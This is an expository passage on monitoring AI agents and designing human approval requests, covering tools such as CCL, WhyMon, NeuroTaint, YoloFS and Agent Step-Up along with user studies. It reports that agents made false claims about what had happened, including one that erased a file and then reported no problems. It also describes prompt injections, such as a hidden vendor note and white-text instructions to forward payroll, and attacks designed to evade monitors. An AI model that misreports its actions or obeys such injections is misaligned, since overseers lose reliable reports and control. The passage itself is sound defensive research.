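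The recorded history of a request can be incomplete without appearing so. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stores a confidential revenue forecast in its long-term memory and uses it in a report three days later. A monitor that starts a new graph for each session treats the forecast as an ordinary note with no history and may allow the report. To prevent this, the paper's auditing tool, NeuroTaint, saves the labels with the stored text and restores them when the agent retrieves it.

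### Sufficient evidence for each family of rules

The evidence that shows a violation depends on the rule, and so does the damage that a missing log entry can do.

| Rule | Evidence of a violation | What a missing entry could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Data flow | A path from the protected data to the pending call | Another path, or a step that removed the protected data |
| Order | The period in which the step was due, with no such step in it | The required step itself |
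| Cumulative | The amounts that together exceed the limit | Further amounts, or a refund |

If the recorded payments already exceed a budget and refunds don't count, the monitor can report a violation even when a payment is missing from the record, because that payment couldn't bring the total back under the budget. If an order rule requires a test run, the missing entry may be that run, so the right verdict is unknown. Under CCL's definition, the completeness check comes first and the result is unknown in both cases. A builder could refine the definition by checking whether a missing entry could change the verdict.

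#### Data-flow rules

For a data-flow rule, the evidence is an unbroken path from the protected source, through each file between it and the call, to the recipient. Evidence that the agent once read the invoices and is now sending an email shows only that a leak is possible.

#### Order rules

An order violation is harder to document, because the evidence is the absence of an event. Researchers in runtime verification, who check the events of a running program against formal rules, have worked on this problem. Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel present WhyMon, a monitor that attaches a proof to each verdict, in *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*.

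One of their examples is a rule that an author may publish a file only if one of the author's managers approved it within the previous seven days:

```
publish(author, file) -->
    at some point in the past 7 days, for some manager m:
        m manages the author  and  approve(m, file)
```

On day 0 of the example log, Mallory becomes Alice's manager, Merlin becomes the manager of Bob and Charlie, and Mallory approves file 152. On day 4, Merlin approves file 163 and stops managing Charlie. On day 10, Alice, Bob and Charlie each publish file 163, and Charlie also publishes file 152.

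| Published on day 10 | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| File 163, by Bob | Complies | Merlin, his manager, approved it on day 4 |
| File 163, by Alice | Violation | Merlin approved it but has never managed her |
| File 163, by Charlie | Violation | Merlin approved it but no longer managed him |
| File 152, by Charlie | Violation | Nobody approved it between days 3 and 10 |

WhyMon derives such reasons by taking the rule apart. A rule of the form "if A, then B" fails when A is true and B is false, so the proof needs one part for each. "At some point in the past 7 days" is false when the condition fails at every logged moment in that period. "For some manager" is false when it fails for every possible manager. For Charlie's file 152, the parts fit together like this:

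```
Charlie's publication of file 152 on day 10 breaks the rule:
    Charlie published file 152 on day 10
    no manager of his approved it between days 3 and 10:
        day 4:   nobody approved file 152
        day 10:  nobody approved file 152
```

The last lines give the missing step and the places in the log where it was due. The proof leaves out Mallory's approval on day 0 because it came too early to count. "Nobody" covers infinitely many possible names, including ones that never appear in the log. Nothing in the log distinguishes the absent names from one another, so WhyMon groups them and proves the claim once for all of them.

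A valid proof can still leave out a second fault. Mallory has never managed Charlie, so a new approval from Mallory wouldn't make the publication of file 152 comply. This isn't in the proof because the lack of any approval already proves the violation. An agent or approver who tries to repair the fault therefore has to rerun the check afterwards.

Lima and colleagues also wrote a checker that tests each proof against the rule and the log, and they proved the checker correct with a proof assistant, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The checker protects against bugs in the monitor, but it can't detect an event that the recorder missed or a rule that fails to express what its author meant.

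These explanations take extra computation. On a log of about 5 million entries from a Nokia data-collection project, WhyMon took 17 minutes 51 seconds to check one rule about deleting data, while MonPoly, a monitor that reports violations without proofs, took 1 minute 10 seconds. WhyMon's time averages about 0.2 milliseconds per entry, too short for an approver to notice, though other rules may take longer.

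Lima and colleagues didn't test WhyMon on AI agents. To use its method before an action, a monitor would provisionally add the proposed call to the log and check the verdict. Sapien, the policy engine built by Tiffany and colleagues, similarly allows a call only if the trajectory including that call is still the beginning of a permitted sequence. If a policy requires reading the inbox before sending an email, Sapien rejects an early send because its state machine is still in its starting state. The policy permits only reading the inbox from that state, so the missing step can be identified without a full proof.

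#### Cumulative rules

For a cumulative rule, the evidence is the list of events that count toward the limit. In *WHYMON*, Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel show this with a rule that flags a user who tries to log in three times, with 1 to 30 seconds between attempts. For a log with six entries, the explanation includes only user 6's attempts from Norway, Brazil and Australia.

WhyMon's rule language can express a rule about three attempts, but it has no operator for adding amounts, so a spending limit needs a simpler record. Suppose a team may spend 10 credits in 24 hours. It paid 4 credits at 09:00, 3 at 11:00 and 2 at 15:00, and at 16:00 an agent asks to pay 2 more. The monitor should list the three payments, the time and agent for each, the limit and the new total of 11. The times matter because the first payment drops out of the 24-hour period at 09:00 the next day. The same payment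 would then comply, so the approver may decide to wait.

Every contribution to a sum matters, so the list of them can be long. A monitor can group hundreds of small payments under one heading, as long as the approver can open the group. When several agents share the budget, the contributions are spread across several trajectories, and a monitor that records only one of them can't show where the whole total came from.

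### How well CCL finds violations

Hossain and colleagues tested CCL's monitor on 240 scripted checkpoints, which are moments when an agent is about to take a consequential action. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement. Half of the actions were violations, and the rest were matching harmless ones.

| | Alert | Unknown | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 violations | 107 | 6 | 7 |
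| 120 harmless actions | 5 | 2 | 113 |

The monitor detected 89.2 per cent of the violations if unknowns are counted as misses. It caught 38 of the 40 that were visible in the call itself and 69 of the 80 that depended on earlier steps. Of its 112 alerts, 95.5 per cent were correct, but only because half of the checkpoints were violations. When violations are rare, as in the earlier base-rate example, most alerts are false.

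Checks took a median of 24 milliseconds and needed no call to a language model. Hossain and colleagues removed parts of the monitor one at a time to find out which mattered. They also tested the monitor with an incomplete log and against attacks designed to evade it. The last column shows the number of violations that an agent carried out in a separate set of 120 attack runs.

| Version of the monitor | Violations caught that depend on earlier steps | False alerts | Violations carried out |
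|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.2% (69 of 80) | 5 of 120 | 6 of 120 |
| Without ancestry links | 60.0% (48 of 80) | 6 of 120 | 18 of 120 |
| Without accumulated state | 20.0% (16 of 80) | 3 of 120 | 31 of 120 |
| Without the user's policy | 37.5% (30 of 80) | 15 of 120 | 27 of 120 |
| Complete, against evasive attacks | 75.0% (60 of 80) | 5 of 120 | 12 of 120 |
| Complete, with partial logging | 63.8% (51 of 80) | 8 of 120 | 8 of 120 |

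Removing the user's policy tripled false alerts and cut detection by more than half. A general warning about sensitive actions is therefore a poor substitute for checking the restriction the user set. The ancestry links and the stored history are useful only if the monitor has a specific rule to check them against.

Partial logging lowered detection nearly as much as removing the ancestry links, yet agents carried out only 8 violations. The monitor blocked calls with an unknown verdict, so it usually stopped the agent when evidence was missing. This blocking also reduced the share of harmless tasks that agents completed, from 83.3 per cent under full logging to 76.7 per cent.

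In the main experiment, the monitor blocked violations and unknowns without asking a human. Everything was approved in the comparison runs, and the paper reports a separate study of human reviewers.

| Agent's model | Violations carried out, without gate | With gate | Harmless tasks completed, without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52 of 120 | 6 of 120 | 104 of 120 | 100 of 120 |
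| Qwen3-8B | 58 of 120 | 7 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 106 of 120 |

The gate prevented almost nine in ten of the violations, but each agent completed four fewer harmless tasks with it in place. Both models are small, and a more capable agent may reach the same forbidden result by a less obvious route. The evasive attacks followed a fixed strategy, so an attacker who adjusts to the monitor's responses could do better. The test cases came from only 24 pairs of attack and harmless templates, each repeated with variations, so the results are less certain than the number of runs suggests.

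The agents could also take at most 15 actions, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works on a trajectory of several hundred steps. Longer tasks leave more room for gaps in the log, and CCL assumes that the log is complete and nobody can tamper with it. Logs of tools that run shell commands or call outside services often won't meet that condition without extra monitoring, such as Tether's tracing of requests to the operating system.

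### Data the agent read but did not use

A recorder can record what enters and leaves the model, but not which inputs the model used. CCL therefore keeps the ancestry of every input, without assuming that the agent used all of them. This avoids losing a real source, but also includes sources that contributed nothing.

The label on a document can be the set of people allowed to read it, as in some of the experiments by Kolluri and colleagues. When an agent combines two documents, only people who may read both may read the result. If one document is open to Ann, Ben and Cara and the other to Ben, Cara and Dev, the result is open to Ben and Cara:

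{Ann, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dev} = {Ben, Cara}.

Suppose the agent opens the second document, finds nothing relevant and writes a summary of the first. Ann is allowed to read every fact in the summary, but the monitor will flag an attempt to send it to her. The approver will then see a path from the second document, even though none of its contents appear in the summary.

Sequeira and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, obtain a narrower ancestry by requiring the agent to report it. For every argument, the agent must name the sources and state whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The system removes these extra fields before the tool runs. A hijacked agent could give false sources, so the system combines the reports with other checks, including a comparison with earlier legitimate runs. It blocked 94.3 per cent of successful injections on two benchmarks and allowed 95.1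 per cent of harmless runs. An approval request could include such a report, but should present it as the agent's claim rather than as recorded fact.

NeuroTaint checks whether a source affected the call. It first compares the source's text with the call's, looking for shared wording, similar meaning and a unique marker that it adds to the source. If it finds no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call had the source contained something neutral, such as "No relevant information found". The second test matters for the vendor's note because the note caused the agent to copy the raw rows, but none of its text needs to appear in report.csv.

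Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios of their own. In half of them, data from an untrusted source reached or influenced a sensitive call, and in the other half it didn't. A baseline modelled on FIDES treated a path from the source to the call as strong evidence of influence, and it wrongly flagged 106 of the 200 harmless scenarios, compared with 16 for NeuroTaint. NeuroTaint also missed fewer real flows, 13 compared with 92. But 40 of the baseline's misses came from four agent frameworks on which it raised no alerts, so part of the gap in misses may come from how the baseline was set up.

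NeuroTaint examines a trajectory after the agent has finished, so it can't stop a call. But its checks added only a quarter of a second per run on average, and a monitor could run similar ones while a call waits for approval. The safest use of these checks would be to list the sources that show signs of influence first in the approval request, while the cautious ancestry still determines whether the call needs approval. If the monitor instead deleted every source without such signs, it would miss some leaks, because most of NeuroTaint's misses involved data that the agent had reworded several times or stored and retrieved later.

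## What the request shows the approver

After tracing a violation, the monitor has to explain it to someone who may not have followed the task. In the invoice example, a conventional approval prompt would be:

```
Send report.csv to the auditor?            [Refuse]  [Approve]
```

The prompt leaves out the user's restriction and the raw rows in the file, so reading it carefully gives the approver no more reason to refuse. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues more generally that a person in the loop has no meaningful control if they receive the wrong evidence or are involved only after the damage is done.

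### A full request for the invoice example

To judge a sequence of steps, an approver needs:

- the rule or the user's own restriction, in its original words
- the exact call that will run
- the earlier steps that make the call a violation
- the origin of the data
- the combined consequence of the call and those steps
- any gaps in the evidence

For the invoice task, a request with all six might look like this:

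```
Your instruction      "Reconcile the supplier invoices and send the
                      auditor summary totals only."

If you approve        The auditor will receive raw invoice rows.

Pending call          send_email
                        to          auditor@example.com
                        attachment  report.csv

How the agent         E03  selected the raw invoice rows
made report.csv       E04  wrote the selected rows to report.csv

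Origin of the data    Rows: your company's invoices (E01)
                      Auditor's address: your instruction

Also read             A vendor's note from outside the company (E02)

Not known             Whether the note influenced E03 or E04

Agent's explanation   "This is the reconciliation report you
(not checked)         asked for."

    [Open report.csv]   [Open all steps]   [Refuse]   [Approve]
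```

The layout follows the interface that Hossain and colleagues designed for CCL and adds entries for the data's origin, the gaps and the agent's explanation. Their interface quotes the restriction word for word so that the approver doesn't have to rely on memory. A paraphrase such as "send the auditor a summary" would lose the word "only". If the rule belongs to the organisation, the approver may never have seen it, so the request should also name the rule's owner.

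The request takes the details of the pending call from the monitor's record, not from the agent's paraphrase, because a paraphrase can leave details out. For example, an agent could write "Send the report to the auditor" to describe a call that also copies in a second recipient.

The two steps under "How the agent made report.csv" are the ones the monitor found by tracing the attachment backwards. The approver can open the complete log with one click.

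The request describes the data's origin in ordinary words. A monitor might store the same information as a label such as "Confidential, untrusted", but Wang and colleagues argue that such labels don't match how users think about their data. They think this mismatch, more than the effort of labelling, explains why no production system in their survey offered users trust labels. A product can't describe the origin unless it keeps some record of where the data came from.

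CCL's consequence statement describes what will happen without calling it a violation, so the approver still has to compare it with the restriction. This suits the case in which the user has agreed by telephone to share the rows, because the statement is accurate and the user can approve the send without overruling a warning.

Gaps need the same plain treatment. If a script that the recorder couldn't observe had written report.csv, two entries would change:

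```
If you approve        The auditor will receive report.csv, which may
                      contain raw invoice rows.

Not known             What the script wrote to report.csv.
```

The approver can then read the file. For an order rule, a line such as "no test run since the last edit at 14:05" would replace the list of earlier steps.

Sometimes the request must leave out the data itself. If report.csv contained a password, including the password in the request would disclose it to an approver who may have no right to know it. The request can instead label the data as a password and name the file it came from.

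### Commands that hide their effects

Showing the exact call helps only if the approver can work out what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. The reports cover confirmed damage, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. The researchers identified an uninformative approval request as one of the causes in 31 of them.

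Some commands are too complicated to read quickly. In one example, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to replace a word in a file. Codex requested approval for a shell script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word, and searched the file for both the old word and the new one. The script would change only one line, but the user had to read through it to find that out.

A short command can reveal even less. `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation step, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. `cargo build` compiles a project written in Rust, but a malicious dependency can use the build to read the user's private keys, and the approver sees the same command either way.

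People publish reports about things that went wrong, so 31 of 290 isn't an estimate of how many approval prompts are uninformative. But the examples show that an approver can see the complete, exact command and still not know what they are agreeing to.

Zhong and colleagues propose showing users the effects of an agent's commands instead of the commands themselves. They built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. The user reviews a list of files that the agent has added, changed, renamed or deleted, and can discard the changes. Discarding changes can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS asks before the agent opens a protected file and shows the file's path. A user who would have approved `cargo build` can recognise that a build should not be reading a private key.

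On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 per cent of the time with or without YoloFS, but those using it needed fewer answers from the user. The method covers only files. A monitor can't stage an email and take it back later, but it can show the recipients and the attachment's contents before the email goes out.

### The monitor's words before the agent's

The agent can also supply an explanation for the call, and many approval prompts could display it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) sets out 30 design decisions for the program that surrounds a model. Joshi warns against relying on the agent's explanation, because a model can attach a calm explanation to a dangerous command. Under one of the paper's rules, an approval request must show the program's reason for asking before any words from the agent.

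If the approver first reads "This is the reconciliation report you asked for", the send appears to be the last step of the user's task, and the approver may then give less weight to the fact that the file contains raw rows. An agent that has followed injected instructions may repeat the attacker's wording, including a claim that the user has already approved the action.

An agent can also mislead without any attack. Zhong and colleagues examined reports of damage or demonstrated attacks. Where they could determine how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 per cent of the reports and made false claims about what had happened in 11 per cent. One agent erased a file and immediately afterwards reported no problems.

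People often believe an agent's account of what it has done. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed people using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One participant had it add side dishes to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant accepted this, although the basket on the website contained only two. An approval request for the payment should therefore take its list of items from the website.

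The request can still include the agent's explanation, because it may point to useful evidence. If the agent writes that the auditor asked for the underlying rows, the approver can look for the auditor's message. The explanation should come last and be labeled as unverified. The monitor could verify some claims itself, for instance by finding the message and linking to it.

Some invisible characters change the order in which a command's text appears on screen, so the approver may read something different from what will run. Joshi recommends printing such characters as visible codes. A small screen can also hide the evidence, and Joshi suggests that a notification on a locked phone should let the approver refuse a request but not approve it.

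These rules come mainly from one developer's experience with a desktop agent program, together with a study of other programs. Joshi tested that the monitor's reason appears first but did not test whether people who read it first make better decisions.

### The Cumulative Consent Ledger study

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the contents of a request affect people's decisions. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces:

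- The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The second interface showed the exact arguments of the call.
- The chronological log showed the arguments, the user's restriction and every recorded event in order.
- CCL showed the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined consequence.

After two practice trials, each participant decided on 12 requests, for 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests were violations and half were harmless. The tasks covered the same three areas as the monitor's test and took up to 12 steps.

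The main measure was the unsafe approval rate, the share of rule-breaking requests that people approved. An interface could lower this rate by making people refuse everything, so the study also counted how many harmless requests they approved. The workload score comes from a standard questionnaire, and a higher score means a more demanding task.

| Interface | Violations approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median decision time | Workload |
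|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| CCL | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

The unsafe approval rate was 30.8 percentage points lower with CCL than with the conventional prompt. Giving people the facts accounted for 22.5 points of that drop, and organising the same facts around their consequence accounted for the other 8.3.

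The difference between CCL and the log could be due to chance. After adjusting for the type and length of the task, the order of the requests, and differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated the difference at −7.9 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −19.7 to 3.8. The true effect could therefore be a large reduction in unsafe approvals, no effect or a small increase. The researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance, and they describe it as exploratory.

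CCL's other advantages over the log are mostly uncertain as well. Comprehension was 5.1 points higher with CCL after adjustment (interval −4.1 to 14.8). The clearest difference was that participants decided 5.4 seconds faster with CCL (interval 0.1 to 11.0). Workload was almost the same.

The study can't separate the effect of the user's restriction from that of the event history, because the log added both at once. It also used reviewers who hadn't set the tasks. With the first two interfaces, they had to decide without seeing the restriction. A user who wrote "summary totals only" an hour earlier might remember it, so showing the restriction may help such a user less than it helped the volunteers. It should matter more when another department set the restriction.

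The extra evidence has a price. Compared with the conventional prompt, CCL doubled the median decision time and led participants to refuse more harmless requests. Suppose that violations are as rare as in the earlier base-rate example, one request in 48, and that people decide as they did in the study:

| For every 48 requests | Violations approved | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 0.55 | 3.9 |
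| CCL | 0.24 | 6.7 |

CCL would lead to about nine extra refusals of harmless calls for each violation it stopped. That may be worthwhile when the violation would send customer data outside the company and a wrong refusal only makes the agent retry once, but it would not be worthwhile for minor violations. The figures would differ in real use, because people who rarely see a violation decide differently from the volunteers.

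Even with CCL, participants approved almost a quarter of the violations, although half of the requests they saw were malicious. This is another reason to deny outright any call that no one is allowed to approve.

### Violations that pass through several files

CCL showed no advantage over the log for violations that depended on a chain of steps; participants approved 7 of 30 with each. But on the longest tasks, they approved 13 of 60 violations with CCL and 20 of 60 with the log. These groups are small and overlap, so the figures only suggest where CCL falls short.

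Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single sentence is too compressed for such cases. They suggest a small diagram of the data's path or a step-by-step derivation, neither of which they tested. For a longer version of the invoice task, the path could look like this:

```
invoices    -- copied rows -->            rows.csv
rows.csv    -- removed duplicate rows --> clean.csv
clean.csv   -- sorted by supplier -->     report.csv
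report.csv  -- pending send -->           auditor
```

The approver mainly needs to know whether any step turned the rows into totals, and can now see that none did. The sentence "report.csv was built from raw invoice rows" doesn't show this, because it would also be true of a file of totals.

A diagram can also make a bad sequence look orderly. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways of summarising an agent's finished work with 12 participants, who judged whether its answer was correct. Participants recognised only 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's process, compared with 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the evidence for each. The researchers hadn't balanced the tasks across the designs, so part of the gap may come from the flowchart being paired with harder tasks.

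Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. The flowchart encouraged this by showing the overall plan instead of how well the agent carried out each step. A diagram for an approval request should therefore show what happened to the data at each step, not the agent's plan.

### Warnings without evidence

The volunteers in the CCL study knew that their job was to approve or refuse. Li, Dai and colleagues found in *Are You Sure?* (2026) that people using an agent for their own work notice much less. They asked 303 people to complete three tasks each with an agent that the researchers had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a job application manipulated the agent's ranking of candidates. In another, the agent leaked private information by email and deleted the evidence.

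Afterwards, participants answered whether they had noticed anything unusual. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing, and compared three kinds of warning:

| Warning | Noticed anything unusual |
|---|---|
| A disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every response | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task | 25.0% |

With the disclaimer, only 2.7 per cent of participants correctly identified the attack. Participants with advanced coding experience noticed slightly less than the others under all three warnings.

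The comparison between warnings is less reliable than the low overall rates, because the paper describes groups of 101, 103 and 99 people but reports results for groups of 183, 60 and 60. Every task contained an attack, so the study doesn't show how often an alert would make people suspect harmless work.

Warnings sometimes had the opposite of their intended effect. Among participants who missed the attack, those who had seen the reminders or alerts often trusted the agent more afterwards. Some took the warnings as a sign that the system was looking after them. A line such as "This action may be risky" in an approval request could also increase trust in the agent, because it gives the approver nothing to check.

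The interrupting alert worked best where checking was easy. In the cover letter task, the share of people who noticed something rose from 6.3 per cent with the disclaimer to 40 per cent with the alert, but in the email task it rose only from 9.3 to 15 per cent. A participant could reread a letter in a minute, but finding the leak in the email task meant searching a mailbox. An approval request can reduce that work by showing the relevant message and the private data it contains. In the invoice example, the request could show the first two rows of report.csv below the consequence statement, if the approver is allowed to see them.

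### Blind trust in the summary

A clear consequence statement could also lead approvers to stop examining the evidence and accept the monitor's account. Hossain and colleagues themselves warn that a confident but incorrect summary could cause the over-reliance that CCL aims to prevent.

The final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gives some support to this worry. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged whether an agent's answers to finished tasks were correct. For half the tasks, they used the existing interface, which showed the agent's steps and screenshots. For the others, they used a new one that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. A green tick marked each requirement the agent had supposedly met.

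Participants who correctly recognised a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface, compared with 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 73 to 77 per cent, a difference of two answers out of 48. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. These estimates are rough because there were only 12 participants.

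The ticks may explain part of the false confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own reasoning, so the interface showed a green tick beside any requirement the agent wrongly believed it had met. CCL avoids this problem because its facts come from the recorder and it displays no verdict. In its user study, participants' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with CCL than with the log, but every consequence statement in that study was correct. Hossain and colleagues say that a further study should test whether reviewers catch deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries.

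They answer the objection by requiring every claim to link to the events that support it, so that the approver can check it with little effort. People may still not check. In the earlier comparison of summaries, some participants accepted wrong answers because supporting evidence was present, and some didn't open all the screenshots behind a claim. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a related failure, in which 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

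A builder can make the decisive check hard to miss by placing the evidence directly below the claim. If the monitor wrongly described report.csv as a file of totals, two raw rows printed underneath would show the error. The approver could catch it just by reading the request, without having to choose the right link.

The evidence printed in a request can't show the approver what the monitor missed. Suppose the monitor pauses the send because the agent has read the vendor's note, but fails to detect the raw rows. An approver who opens the note and finds it harmless may approve the send, believing the note was the only problem. To prevent this, the request could list which rules the monitor checked and which it couldn't check. Similarly, one participant in the comparison of summaries preferred the list of requirements because only that list showed what the agent had failed to find.

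## What an approval permits afterwards

An approval doesn't change the history that made the monitor stop the call. After the user lets the agent send report.csv to the auditor, the file still contains raw invoice rows, and the agent has still read the vendor's note. The monitor therefore has to decide whether the earlier "yes" covers each later call that this history affects, such as a similar call proposed a minute later.

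### Four ways to record a "yes"

Suppose the user has agreed by telephone to give the auditor the rows and therefore approves the send. The monitor can update its records in four ways:

- waive the rule for this call and change nothing else
- relabel report.csv as Public
- amend the rule so that raw invoice rows may go to this auditor
- clear the session's history and start again in CLEAN

The email goes out in every case, but the agent's next calls get different answers. In the table, rows.csv is another file of raw rows that the agent wrote before the approval.

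| Next call | Waive this call | Relabel report.csv | Amend the rule | Clear the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send report.csv to the auditor again | Asks | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Send report.csv to another outsider | Asks | Allowed | Asks | Allowed |
| Send rows.csv to the auditor | Asks | Asks | Allowed | Allowed |
| Send rows.csv to another outsider | Asks | Asks | Asks | Allowed |

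Waiving the call fits the approval request best, because the request showed the user only one call. In the two-state machine for the invoice task, the monitor runs the send once and stays in the RAW state. The drawback is that the user has to approve more calls. For example, if the auditor wants a corrected copy an hour later, the agent has to ask again.

Relabelling the file as Public permits much more than the agreement with the auditor does, because a Public file may go to anyone and every copy inherits the label. The monitor must also attach the new label to the file's current contents rather than to its name. Otherwise the agent could add suppliers' bank details to report.csv the next day and send them under the earlier decision.

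Amending the rule makes sense if the auditor will need more rows during the audit. It also gives the auditor access to next month's invoices, which the user may not have considered on the phone. The finance department's ban on sending bank details still applies.

Clearing the history is easy to build and the most dangerous of the four. The monitor loses the label on rows.csv, which had nothing to do with the request. It also stops treating the agent's context as untrusted, even though the context still contains the vendor's note and its hidden instructions.

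A sensible default is to waive the call and offer anything wider as a separate choice that spells out its effect:

```
[Refuse]
[Send this file once]
[Let the agent send raw invoice rows to auditor@example.com
 until the audit closes on 30 November]
```

### Spending limits and skipped steps

A monitor that enforces a spending limit must either count the approved excess towards the total or leave it out. The team in the earlier example may spend 10 credits in 24 hours, has spent 9, and asks at 16:00 to pay 2 more. Once the approver accepts, the team's actual spending is 11 credits.

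| How the monitor records it | Total against limit | Further spending without a request | Real total after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the payment | 11 of 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Leave the payment out | 9 of 10 | 1 | 12 |
| Count it and raise the limit to 15 | 11 of 15 | 4 | 15 |
| Reset the total to zero | 0 of 10 | 10 | 21 |

Counting the payment keeps the record accurate, but every further payment then needs approval until 09:00 the next day, when the oldest payment stops counting and the total falls to 7. An approver who expects more payments can raise the limit for the day and still know the maximum the team can spend. Leaving the payment out makes sense only if another budget covers it, in which case the monitor should count it under that budget.

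A standing permission shouldn't switch off a cumulative limit either. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes Agent Step-Up (ASU), a gateway that holds an agent's consequential calls until the user approves them on a phone. By default, ASU lets a user's agents take five actions that change something, or spend 200 dollars, in ten minutes. Beyond that, the user has to approve the next call even if a standing permission covers it. This prevents an agent from splitting a large payment into small ones that each fall within the permission.

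When the user approves an action despite a skipped step, the monitor should log the waiver as a separate event rather than record the step as completed. Suppose the test server is down and the user approves a commit without the tests. The monitor should log an event such as "the user waived the tests for this commit at 14:10". The commit rule can accept the waiver in place of a pass, and a rule that allows deployment only after the tests have passed can ignore it. If the monitor recorded the tests as passed, the record would be false, and the deployment rule would let the same code into production although the user agreed only to a commit.

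A waiver shouldn't last longer than the completed step would have. A test pass lapses when the agent edits the code, so a waiver of the tests should lapse then too. The reason for the step also remains, so the agent can test the code it has already committed once the server is running again, and the monitor can keep the waived step on a list until then. Doing a step late doesn't always help. If an airline's agent skips an identity check and reads out a booking to a stranger, a later check can't undo the disclosure.

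### Endorsing the data instead of approving each call

Some approvals apply to data rather than to a call. Endorsement is a person's decision to treat untrusted data as trusted from then on. In the earlier example of an email with ten tasks, Prudentia, the agent built by Kolluri and colleagues, can ask the user to endorse the email before the model reads it. If the user agrees, the monitor relabels the email as trusted. The model's context then stays trusted after it reads the email, so the user gives one endorsement instead of ten approvals.

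Each time Prudentia opens untrusted data, it decides whether to ask for endorsement. An agent that only has to summarise an email won't make a consequential call afterwards, so a request would interrupt the user unnecessarily. On tasks that depend on the contents of untrusted data, Prudentia reduced the number of requests by a factor of up to 2.5. The runs contained no attacks, so this figure doesn't measure how often people would endorse an email they should have rejected.

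A mistaken endorsement can do more damage than a mistaken approval. Suppose the email contains an eleventh item, in white text on a white background, that tells the agent to forward the payroll file to an outsider. With per-call approval, the agent must ask before forwarding the file, and the reviewer sees the recipient and the attachment, whereas after an endorsement the agent can forward it without asking.

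Prudentia permits an agent to send data if every recipient may read it, or if the agent decided on the send in a trusted context. Endorsement restores the trusted context, so it also lifts the restriction on who may receive the data. In the invoice task, a user who endorsed the vendor's note would be judging whether the note was genuine, but the agent could then send raw rows to anyone. A builder can prevent this by applying secrecy rules whether or not the context is trusted. The approval request can also let the user endorse only the ten visible items, as a list, while the rest of the email stays untrusted.

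Declassification is the counterpart for secrecy, where a person decides that secret data can be treated as less secret. Kolluri and colleagues considered adding it to Prudentia but decided against it. In their view, whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, and approving individual calls accounts for this better than a blanket decision. An approver can often judge an email by reading it, but whether a salary table may leave the company depends on who will receive it and why, which the approver learns only when the agent proposes a call.

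### A checklist for exceptions

Andrei Sabelfeld and David Sands, in *Declassification: Dimensions and Principles* (2009), sort deliberate releases of secret information by what a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. They were writing about programs, but a builder can ask the same questions about any exception to a rule. For the auditor, the answers might be:

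| Question | Too wide | Narrow enough |
|---|---|---|
| What? | All invoice data | Rows for the disputed invoices, without bank details |
| Who decides? | Whoever answers the request | The user, for the user's own restriction |
| Where? | Any outside address | Email to auditor@example.com |
| When? | From now on | Until the audit closes, at most five sends |

Relabelling report.csv specifies which file the approval covers, but not where the file can go or when. Amending the rule for the auditor specifies the destination, but the amendment covers every invoice indefinitely unless the user adds limits.

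ASU settles most of these questions in advance with standing permissions. When a user ticks "allow similar", ASU caps any amount, limits the length of free text, and fixes every other argument at its approved value. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses always stay fixed. The permission covers one tool in one session, with an expiry time and caps on the number of uses and the total amount.

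An agent with permission to email the auditor could still break a data-flow rule by pasting raw invoice rows into the free text of the message. A standing exception should therefore lift only one named rule, and the monitor should keep checking each call against all the others.

Standing permissions can help or harm, depending on how carefully the user grants them. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an attack in which an agent tries to extend a permission to a new recipient. One simulated approver read the main fields of each request but sometimes overlooked a changed recipient. The attack got past this approver in 20 per cent of trials without standing permissions and in none with them, because ASU kept the recipient fixed. Another approver accepted 30 per cent of requests without reading them. Against this approver, standing permissions raised the attack's success rate from 30 to 70 per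 cent, because one careless tick also approved the later uses. No people took part, and the researchers chose the error rates.

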